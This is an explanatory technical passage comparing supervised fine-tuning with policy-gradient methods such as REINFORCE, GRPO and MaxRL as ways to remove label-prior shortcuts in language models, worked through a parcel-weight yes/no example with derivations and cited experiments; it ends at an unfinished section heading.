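# Policy-gradient and supervised training compared as ways to remove label-prior shortcuts in language models

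## Label-prior shortcuts and the two ways of training

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on narrower material so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. In this further training, a model can score well without learning the task. If most of the right answers in the data are "yes", a model that learns only to say "yes" will be right most of the time.

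Developers mostly choose between two methods for further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model correct answers and makes them more probable. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more probable. The method that better removes the habit of guessing is not necessarily the one with the higher benchmark score.

### An example with parcels

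Suppose a training set contains 1,000 questions like "The parcel weighs 4 kg and the limit is 5 kg. Is the parcel within the limit?", with varying numbers, and 700 of the answers are "yes". A model can learn from examples that the answer is "yes" whenever the weight does not exceed the limit. Applying this rule gets every question right, but a model that ignores the numbers and always says "yes" still gets 70% right.

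The label prior is how often each answer occurs in the training data, here 70% "yes" and 30% "no". A model uses the label-prior shortcut when it answers from those frequencies instead of from the content of the question. In the extreme form, called majority collapse, it gives the most common label for every question.

Real datasets have a similar label imbalance. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of about 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. In the training set, 62.31% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" scores about 62%. The best model trained on this data alone reached 69.6%, only about 7 points higher. Human annotators reached 90%, and the best model at the time, which was first trained on another dataset, reached 80.4%. Clark and colleagues also found that "yes" was the answer to 80% of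 the yes/no questions in two older datasets, QuAC and MS MARCO.

### Shortcuts and mechanisms

Relying on the label prior is one kind of shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. One of the paper's examples is similar to the parcels. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans well, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system had made a scan, for instance from a metal token visible in the picture, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

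Other shortcuts depend on an answer's position. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) gives "prefer option A" as an example, and lists agreeing with the user as another shortcut. Models can also use surface cues, such as words or word pairs that go with certain labels. *Learning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that fact-checking classifiers that saw only the claim did about as well as classifiers that also saw the evidence. A model can also memorise the answers to particular training questions, which gives a perfect training score but doesn't help with new ones.

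Models rarely learn only one of these. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) trained models on data where several shortcuts worked, and the models learned a mixture. According to the paper, how much a model relies on a shortcut depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn and how many training examples contradict it. The parcel data has many contradicting examples, the 300 questions whose answer is "no", so a competent learner has a good chance of finding the rule.

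Ideally, the model would instead have a mechanism, an internal computation that uses the input features determining the right answer, so that the answer changes when they change. In the parcel example, the network has to represent the weight and the limit, compare them, and use the result to answer. This computation need not follow the steps a person would write down, but a stored table of the training questions is not a mechanism, because it has no answer for a weight it does not contain.

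A model can also contain both a shortcut and a mechanism. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about how the data arise, the log-odds of a trained model's prediction (the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities) are the sum of a term for the relevant content and a term for the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the label prior adds to the log-odds in the same way. With a 70/30 split, it contributes ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of "yes". For a 9 kg parcel with a 5 kg limit, a model that compares numbers well has such strong evidence for "no" that the 0.85 makes no difference. But if the same model can barely tell 5.02 from 4.98, the 0.85 determines its answer for parcels that close to the limit. Reliance on the label prior is therefore a matter of degree, and a model can have learned the rule but still guess in close cases.

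### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. SFT takes a fixed set of questions with correct answers and adjusts the network to make those answers more probable. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes out the quantity to minimise for one question:

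$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $y^*$ is the given correct answer, made of $T$ tokens. The answer's $t$-th token is $y^*_t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The probabilities the model assigns are written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Averaged over the dataset, this loss is the cross-entropy between the given answers and the model's probabilities.

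For the parcels, the answer is a single token, so the sum has only one term. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the correct answer is "no" and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.20. Training changes the parameters in small steps, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

Supervised training grades the model on the probability it assigns to somebody else's answer, and the model never produces an answer of its own. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides training methods mainly by whether the answers are supplied from outside (off-policy learning) or sampled from the current model (on-policy learning). In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as choosing actions, with each token as an action.

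### Policy-gradient training

In policy-gradient training, the model first samples an answer from its own probabilities, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 will answer "yes" about seven times in ten. A verifier, which is a program or another model, then assigns the answer a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In what follows, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

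An outcome reward differs from an "outcome reward model", although the names invite confusion. The latter is a trained network which predicts, token by token, whether a solution will end in a correct answer; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature uses even this term in several ways. The same book contrasts it with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. For the parcels the contrast has a sharp consequence. A "yes" that came from comparing the numbers and a "yes" that came from habit both earn 1, and no inspection of that single reward can tell them apart. (SFT has the same blindness, since it raises the probability of the correct token however the network arrived at it.)

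The oldest method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward, and the formula for that direction is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average reward of a model with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model samples. $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the change to the parameters that most quickly makes the sampled answer more probable. The baseline $b(x)$ is a number that may depend on the question but not on the sampled answer. Plain REINFORCE sets it to zero.

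The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central difficulty of the method as a gradient that is easy to write down but hard to estimate reliably from a limited number of samples. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own samples is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it zero. The baseline does change individual updates. With a baseline of 0.7, a correct answer counts +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7, so the update makes a wrong answer less probable, whereas plain REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward would ignore it.

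Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, "mean" is the average reward in the group and "std" its standard deviation. The advantage then takes the place of $r - b$ in the REINFORCE formula, for every token of the answer. Suppose the model answers one parcel question ten times and is right seven times. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each correct answer gets about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53.

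*DeepSeekMath* adds a limit on how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. It samples 64 answers per question and scores them with a trained reward model. Later work often uses a verifier's 0/1 score instead, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does.

If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the question provides no training signal. This matters for a model that already says "yes" to everything. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that this happens both when a model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong, and the confidently wrong cases are where learning would help most.

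*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and policy gradients as the same gradient, differing only in where the answers come from and how much weight each one gets. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed dataset and each has a weight of 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO to a 0/1 reward and arrives at the SFT gradient, computed on the model's own correct answers. Any difference in how SFT and policy gradients treat a shortcut must therefore come from the source of the answers or their weights, including the negative weight on wrong ones. For yes/no questions, it can hardly come from the information supplied, because learning that "yes" was wrong also reveals that "no" was right.

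### Telling a shortcut from a mechanism

The usual way to test a model, on a random held-out portion of the data, cannot expose a shortcut because the shortcut also works on that portion. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, using data in which the shape's position correlated with its type. The network learned to classify by position and did very well on held-out pictures with the same pattern. An out-of-distribution test, whose rules, labels or inputs differ from those of training, exposed the shortcut.

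Sometimes counting the same answers in a better way is enough to reveal a label-prior shortcut. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 parcel questions with the 70/30 split. Model A always says "yes", while Model B compares the numbers, but not very well.

| Correct answer | Questions | A says "yes" | A says "no" | B says "yes" | B says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 700 | 700 | 0 | 490 | 210 |
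| no | 300 | 300 | 0 | 90 | 210 |

Models A and B both get 700 questions right, an accuracy of 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within the two classes. Model A gets all of the "yes" questions right and none of the "no" questions, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip. Model B gets 70% of each right, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. A model that says "yes" at random 90% of the time would also have a balanced accuracy of 50%, although its ordinary accuracy would be 66%.

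Balanced accuracy exposes a model that relies on the overall label prior, but not one that uses only part of the question to find a better prior. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, studied visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. In the standard dataset, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting with "Is the man standing". Equalizing the number of "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not remove these patterns.

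A stricter test changes the label frequencies between training and testing. If only 30% of the parcels in the test are within the limit, Model A's accuracy drops from 70% to 30% and Model B's doesn't change. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, did this for visual questions by re-sorting a dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test sets. On yes/no questions, the accuracy of a rule that always gave the most common training answer for the question type fell from 71.31% to 14.70%. A model that saw the question but not the picture fell from 79.05% to 35.72%, and the standard model, which saw both, fell from 79.82% to 34.53%. Seeing the picture had therefore added less than one point before the change, and afterwards the model with the picture did slightly worse than the one without. A smaller fall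 is harder to interpret, because a model with a real but weak mechanism will sensibly use the label prior in unclear cases, and so will also lose points when the frequencies change.

Paired questions largely avoid that ambiguity. Each pair has two inputs that differ only in the deciding feature, such as a 4 kg and a 6 kg parcel with the same 5 kg limit, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Model A gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs. Goyal and colleagues built such a set by asking people to find, for each photograph and question, a similar photograph with a different answer. The strongest model they tested scored 60.36 on the original data and 54.22 on the paired data. Retraining it on paired data of the same size as the original training set raised its score to 56.08. That gain came from ordinary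 supervised training on better-chosen examples, so any comparison of training methods has to use the same data for each, or it may credit the method with an improvement that came from the data.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) had people edit clipart scenes until the answer to a question flipped. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020) applied the idea to text by having people rewrite BoolQ questions. This produced 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters of near neighbours, and the answer to 56% of the questions was still "yes". Matton and colleagues instead leave the relevant content alone and change only the shortcut feature, such as the gender of the pronouns in a biography, so a sound model should give the same answer both times.

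Another test is to rename the labels, asking for "fits" and "exceeds" instead of "yes" and "no". The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes models preferring certain label names even without any context. A preference for a particular word should disappear when that word is no longer a label. Failure on this test is harder to interpret than success, because the model may compare weights correctly but have learned to report the result only in the words it trained on.

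These tests all look at behaviour. A more direct test intervenes on the activations, the numbers the network computes between question and answer. If one records the activations that encode the object's weight in a 6 kg question, inserts them while the model processes a 4 kg question, and the answer flips to "no", then the network was using the weight. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that add a pattern representing some concept to a model's activations and test whether the model detects the addition. A habit of saying "yes" would look like success here, so the experimenters also counted how often models reported an insertion when there had been none, and found no such reports. They also checked whether the inserted patterns merely pushed the model towards affirmative answers, and found evidence against that explanation.

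### The claim

This section examines the claim that rewarding only correct answers discourages guessing from label frequencies better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. The claim has some intuitive appeal because SFT trains the model to match a set of answers, including their label frequencies. Reward-based training instead scores the model's own answers and gives no reward for a wrong guess.

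But a constant "yes" earns the reward on 70% of the parcels. If a model cannot yet use the question, SFT pulls its probabilities towards 70/30, while the reward pulls them towards always answering "yes". *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly argues, in general terms, that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence and reinforcement learning produces overconfidence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes models that learn the shortcut during reinforcement learning, raising the probability of frequent answers regardless of the input. That training had no correct answers to check against, so it bears on the claim only as a warning about weak verifiers.

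A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model, train them on the same questions with the same label frequencies, and score them on pairs or on changed label frequencies as well as on plain accuracy. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Some use preference training (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling during training. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, as a policy gradient with a baseline does, but if DPO outperforms SFT, that is at best indirect evidence for on-policy reward.

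## What each update does to a model that guesses from label frequencies

For a one-token answer, SFT and the policy gradient update the model in the same direction on any single question and differ only in the size of the update. That difference is enough to explain why a model that guesses from label frequencies matches those frequencies under SFT but collapses to the most common label under the policy gradient.

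### A single question

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. SFT increases $\log p_c$. Policy-gradient training increases the average reward. Since the correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, the average reward for this question is simply $p_c$. The derivative of the logarithm connects the two gradients:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\, p_c}_{\text{expected policy gradient}} = \; p_c \times \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log p_c}_{\text{SFT gradient}}$$

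For any network, the expected policy gradient is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by $p_c$, the model's current probability of the correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the equivalent fact that dividing the policy gradient by $p_c$ gives the SFT gradient.

The factor $p_c$ appears because policy-gradient training reinforces the correct answer only when the model samples it, whereas SFT reinforces it every time the question comes up. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

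Logits are the scores that the network gives to the possible answers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The SFT gradient on the correct answer's logit is $1-p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The policy gradient on the same logit is $p_c$ times the SFT gradient, or $p_c(1-p_c)$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$ in a large group with 0/1 rewards, so its gradient is $\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$.

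| Probability of the correct answer | SFT | Policy gradient | GRPO, large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |

SFT makes its largest updates where the model gives the correct answer the least probability. The policy gradient is equally weak on questions the model almost always gets wrong and those it almost always gets right, and it is strongest in between. GRPO follows the same pattern, but its updates shrink less at the extremes. GRPO's weight relative to SFT is $\sqrt{p_c/(1-p_c)}$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. This ratio is about 0.1 when $p_c$ is 1% and about 10 when it is 99%.

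Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, trace the difference to the objectives. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, while SFT takes their logarithm. The logarithm makes the loss extremely large when the model gives a correct answer a near-zero probability. Under a 0/1 reward, any one question can reduce expected reward by at most 1.

### A model that ignores the question

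Now suppose that the model can't use the question at all, perhaps because it has not yet learned to compare numbers. It then has a single set of logits for every question. Write $q_k$ for the share of questions whose correct answer is $k$ (the label prior) and $p_k$ for the probability that the model gives to $k$. Averaging each method's gradient on logit $k$ over all the questions gives:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad q_k - p_k \qquad\qquad \text{policy gradient:}\quad p_k\Big(q_k - \sum_j q_j p_j\Big)$$

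The SFT gradient is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every label, so SFT converges to the label prior. In the policy gradient, the sum $\sum_j q_j p_j$ is the model's accuracy when it samples answers, and a label gains whenever its frequency exceeds that accuracy. The accuracy is a weighted average of the label frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The most common label therefore keeps gaining until it has all the probability, which is majority collapse. An answer that never earns the reward, such as "I can't tell", loses its probability in the process.

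If 70% of the labels are "yes" and 30% are "no", and the model answers "yes" with probability $p$, the policy gradient on the "yes" logit is $0.4\,p(1-p)$. This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the model moves towards always answering "yes". SFT stops at $p = 0.7$. If both models sample their answers, the SFT model is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, and the policy-gradient model is right 70% of the time once it always answers "yes".

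The policy-gradient model has higher ordinary accuracy because it always outputs "yes", which is the best guess without seeing the parcels' weights. But it has learned no more about parcels than the SFT model has, and both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The difference in ordinary accuracy also depends on sampling. If the user always takes the most probable answer, the SFT model outputs "yes" every time too, and the two models give identical answers. The SFT model does keep a 30% probability for "no", which matters for further training.

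The outcomes differ because the pushes from the two kinds of question can balance under SFT but not under the policy gradient. Under SFT, the "yes" questions push with a total strength of $0.7(1-p)$ and the "no" questions push back with $0.3p$. The "no" push grows as the model gives "no" less probability, and the two balance at $p = 0.7$. Under the policy gradient, the strengths are $0.7\,p(1-p)$ and $0.3\,p(1-p)$, so the ratio is seven to three in favor of "yes" at every value of $p$.

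With two labels, GRPO's normalisation multiplies the pushes towards "yes" and "no" by the same amount. Their ratio stays at seven to three, so the model still collapses to "yes", but faster. At $p = 0.7$, the net push towards "yes" is about 0.18 under GRPO and 0.084 under the plain policy gradient.

If each of $K$ labels is correct equally often, every guesser has an accuracy of $1/K$, so the average policy gradient on each logit is zero. The model can still drift randomly because each update uses a limited number of samples. The random steps shrink as the probability of one label approaches 1, so a model that has drifted close to "always yes" can stay there for a long time under policy-gradient training, whereas SFT returns it to 50/50.

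If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a developer could leave the data unbalanced and compensate by giving a reward of 7/3 for a correct "no" and 1 for a correct "yes". This works for plain REINFORCE, since $0.3 \times 7/3 = 0.7$. It fails for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so multiplying all of a group's rewards by 7/3 leaves the advantages unchanged. With GRPO, the developer has to change how often each kind of question appears.

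### When the correct answer is rarely sampled

A model that has almost collapsed gives "yes" a probability of 99% and "no" 1%. When the correct answer to a question about an overweight parcel is "no", both methods push up the "no" logit, but the gradient is 0.99 under SFT and 0.0099 under policy-gradient training, a hundred times smaller.

The average update is small because updates are rare. If GRPO samples 8 answers, the chance that at least one of them is "no", the correct answer, is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. The other 92.3% of groups contain only wrong answers and provide no signal. In a group with one correct answer, that answer gets a large advantage of about 2.65. Sampling 64 answers raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 47%, but takes eight times as much compute.

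A fixed baseline helps only slightly. It penalises each wrong "yes" even when the whole group is wrong, but when "yes" already has a probability of 99%, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01 because the softmax is nearly flat there. SFT would make a large update from the same information.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. For any question $x$, they bound the size of the policy gradient by the spread of the rewards:

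$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the average reward on the question, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the parameters. $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If nearly all answers get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is the worst possible. The bound also covers graded rewards and long answers. For a one-token answer and a 0/1 reward, the policy-gradient column of the table above is exactly the variance of the reward, and the GRPO column is exactly its standard deviation.

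Razin and colleagues then tested whether the problem came from the gradient itself or from unlucky sampling. They used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. The tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs), and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are).

Each network first learned to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each input. It was then fine-tuned, with either policy gradient or supervised fine-tuning, on a single correct label per input. For some inputs, this label was outside the earlier set, so the network initially gave it almost no probability. On those inputs, policy gradient failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. Both methods did well on the remaining inputs.

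A collapsed guesser is in a similar situation, since it also has to abandon an answer it learned earlier. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear model, policy gradient takes time at least on the order of $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT takes at most on the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. When the correct answer has a probability of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so these bounds are about 100 and 2.3, ignoring unknown constant factors.

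The same difficulty appeared in their tests on text generation, which used the small models GPT-2 and T5-base and the policy-gradient method PPO. In three of seven datasets, a considerable share of the inputs had low reward with almost no spread. On one of these, a dataset of questions about stories called NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Running SFT first raised this to 0.54. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied answers did not help. With only 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, the later reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward that followed a full SFT phase.

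Training a model on an unbalanced set of yes/no questions is a direct way to teach it to answer "yes" to every question. Such a model is an extreme case because it is near-certain of one output. Razin and colleagues remark that language models are rarely this certain, barring extreme cases, which is a fair description of models producing free text.

### Changing the weight on hard questions

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy called MaxRL, which still uses only sampled answers and a 0/1 reward. REINFORCE adds up the updates from the correct samples and divides by the total number of samples. MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples instead, so a single correct sample keeps its full weight even when many others fail. In code, the advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the mean (GRPO divides by the standard deviation). Groups with no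 correct samples still contribute nothing to the update.

The division changes what the training maximises. Relative to the plain policy gradient, each question gets the weight

$$w_T(p_c) = \frac{1-(1-p_c)^T}{p_c}$$

where $T$ is one less than the number of samples in the group. For $T = 1$ the weight is 1, which is the plain policy gradient. As $T$ grows, the weight approaches $1/p_c$, which is SFT. Larger groups therefore do more than reduce noise, since they move the objective itself towards that of SFT.

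Under this formula, a guesser in the parcels example moves from majority collapse toward matching the prior as $T$ increases. With $T = 2$ the model still ends up always saying "yes". With $T = 3$ it settles at about 88% "yes", and with $T = 7$ (groups of eight) at about 72%. Majority collapse therefore results from giving too little weight to questions that the model usually gets wrong, and it can be avoided while still using sampling and a 0/1 reward.

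The researchers compared the objectives directly by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 20 epochs under each one. The training data was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Cross-entropy training, the counterpart of SFT, used the labels as targets. In the sampling methods, the network drew classes from its own probabilities and received a reward of 1 for the right class. The researchers tried eight learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and used 0.1, which generally worked well for all objectives.

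The image classifier improved steadily when trained with cross-entropy. REINFORCE with a baseline made no meaningful progress, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to cross-entropy when given enough samples. An untrained network that spreads its guesses over 1,000 classes is right about once in a thousand tries, so the policy gradient is near its weakest at the start of training.

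The researchers also measured gradient size on 1,000 validation images partway through training. As the formulas predict, the gradient was largest with cross-entropy and MaxRL when the model gave the correct class a probability near zero, and with GRPO when that probability was near 50%. This supports the account of how the updates work, but it provides little evidence about majority collapse, because ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size and a constant answer gets almost no reward. The researchers did not vary the label frequencies or look for shortcuts.

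The language-model experiments compared MaxRL with other policy-gradient methods, but not with SFT. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four. In 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, it was also more likely than both GRPO and the original model to find a correct answer among many attempts. In a smaller experiment on school mathematics problems, GRPO and a related method pushed the success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad range. The same thing happens when a guessing model collapses to always answering "yes", because its success rate goes to 1 on the "yes" questions and to 0 on the "no" questions.

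SFT can also give some problems less weight than others. Ousherovitch and Tewari reduced the weight on problems that a 7-billion-parameter model would probably solve within 64 attempts. The model's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 67.6%, while its single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors were around 2 points, so the gain is clearer than the loss.

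### Several equally correct answers

The policy gradient compares more favourably with SFT when a question has several equally good answers than when it has only one. Suppose "yes", "fits" and "fine" are all correct for a light parcel, but the person who wrote the training answers used "fits" nine times out of ten. SFT teaches the model to do the same. The policy gradient's reward is 1 for all three words, so it doesn't reflect that person's preference.

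Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show how a preference for certain words can produce wrong answers. In their model, each answer is one token with one of two meanings, and each meaning has several wordings. The logits are linear functions of the question's features. A fixed rule decides which meaning is correct, and the training answers always have the correct meaning but favour some wordings. They split the parameters into a part for meaning and a part for wording.

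For meaning, the reinforcement-learning update again equals the SFT update multiplied by the total probability of the correct meaning, as in the identity above. If the model begins with no preference between wordings, the exact policy gradient never creates one, whereas SFT learns a preference and ties it to whatever features are typical of the training questions.

The harm arises because the model outputs the single highest-scoring token. Suppose the correct answer for an overweight parcel is "no", and the model gives six "no" words a total probability of 55%, spread evenly, and a single "yes" word 40%. Each "no" word has about 9%, so the model answers "yes" even though the "no" words have more probability in total.

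Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can damage a skill the model already has. Both methods start from a model that answers an earlier task perfectly and favours no wording over another, and then train it on a second task. The second task's questions must differ on average from a neutral centre, and its training answers must favour one wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions, SFT causes errors on both tasks for a period during training, while the exact policy gradient causes none. If training continues with small enough steps, the SFT errors eventually shrink to zero.

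In simulations with eight tasks in a row, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate when updates were averaged over 10,000 questions, and the policy gradient caused none. With only 25 questions per task, both made errors, but SFT made more at every learning rate. The difference under averaged updates disappeared when the training answers used all wordings equally often, which supports the proposed cause.

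The result supports rewarding correct answers, but it doesn't quite support the claim about label priors. In this model each meaning is correct for half of the questions, so always giving one meaning earns no advantage. SFT copies the frequency of wordings among correct answers. The result is also theoretical, covers only one-token answers from a linear model, and assumes a reward for every correct wording. A verifier that accepts only "yes" would bring back the preference among wordings.

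The policy gradient also favours the more common of two equally rewarded answers. The research group Geodesic analysed a softmax model with two equally good answers and one worse answer. Each logit moves by the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose the good answers have probabilities of 50% and 20% and a reward of 1, while the wrong answer has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0. Both good answers then have an advantage of 0.3, but their logits rise by 0.15 and 0.06, which widens the gap between them. Geodesic proves that, with exact gradients, the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. In the group's simulations with sampled answers, even runs that started with equal probabilities developed different preferences, and these varied more when small batches were combined with large steps.

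A policy gradient therefore doesn't copy how often each wording appears in the training answers, but it can amplify the preferences the model already had. The proof by Liang and colleagues avoids this by starting from exact symmetry. A pretrained language model already has word preferences, so it is more realistic to expect SFT to replace them and the policy gradient to strengthen them.

### Conditions for the claim

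A model that ignores the question is an extreme case, since usually some of a model's answers already depend on the content. Suppose instead that the model compares the numbers with probability $m$ and otherwise says "yes". Both strategies give the right answer for a parcel within the limit. For the 30% of parcels that are too heavy, only comparing gives the right answer, so the model is correct with probability $m$.

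The gradient that shifts the model towards comparing is $0.3(1-m)$ under SFT and $0.3\,m(1-m)$ under the policy gradient. Both are positive, so both methods eventually replace guessing from label frequencies with comparing. At $m = 1\%$ the policy gradient is a hundred times weaker, and at $m = 90\%$ the two are nearly equal. Therefore, whether rewarding correct answers removes the shortcut in a realistic amount of training depends mostly on how often the model already compares when training starts. A short phase of SFT beforehand can raise that frequency, as it did for Razin and colleagues.

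Without the overweight parcels, both strategies would always be right, and neither training method would favour comparing. Geodesic simulated a similar case, with two internal strategies that behaved identically in training and differently afterwards, plus a third that usually failed. Which of the first two was more common at the start made no visible difference to the reward curves, but it did affect behaviour after training.

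While the model can't yet use a question's content, training on unbalanced labels rewards it for always giving the most common one. Once it does, questions with less common labels provide little training signal, which makes it harder for the model to learn to use the content later. Balancing the labels removes the average push towards any one of them. The claim for policy-gradient training is therefore most plausible when the data is balanced and the model already gets some questions of each kind right by using their content. But in that setting SFT has no unbalanced prior to copy either, and its gradient on the difficult questions is larger.

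The policy gradient gives little weight to unlikely answers, which can help when some of the training labels are wrong. If a competent model gives a mislabelled answer a probability of 1%, SFT pushes towards the error with a gradient of 0.99 and the policy gradient with 0.0099. Some researchers get the same protection without sampling by multiplying each SFT gradient by the model's probability of the given answer. But the update is just as small when an unlikely label is correct, so the model will also be slow to learn from, for example, overweight parcels that it can't yet recognise.

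## Answers with many steps, learned by copying or by search

When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, each token depends on the tokens before it. In SFT, those earlier tokens come from the training example and are always correct, which is called teacher forcing. In policy-gradient training, the model writes them itself, including any mistakes, and an outcome reward depends only on the final answer.

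Suppose the training answer to a parcel question is "The parcel weighs 4 kg and the limit is 5 kg. 4 is less than 5, so yes." The last word is easy to predict from the correct text before it, because "less" always leads to "yes" and "more" to "no". The hard word to predict is "less", which is right for 70% of the parcels. A model that can't compare numbers learns to write "less" 70% of the time, so the label prior has only moved from the last word to an earlier one. If the answer has 20 tokens and the model always picks "less", it still predicts 98.5% of the training tokens correctly, but 30% of its own final answers are wrong.

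For an outcome reward of 0 or 1, the expected policy gradient on a question $x$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of all texts that earn the reward. Each term is the SFT gradient for one correct text, multiplied by the model's own probability of writing it, just as for one-token answers. If only one text counts as correct, the policy gradient points in the same direction as SFT on that question. Search can teach something different only when several texts earn the reward. That set can include sound reasoning, but also nonsense followed by a lucky "yes", or no reasoning at all.

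### A path-finding task that defeats SFT

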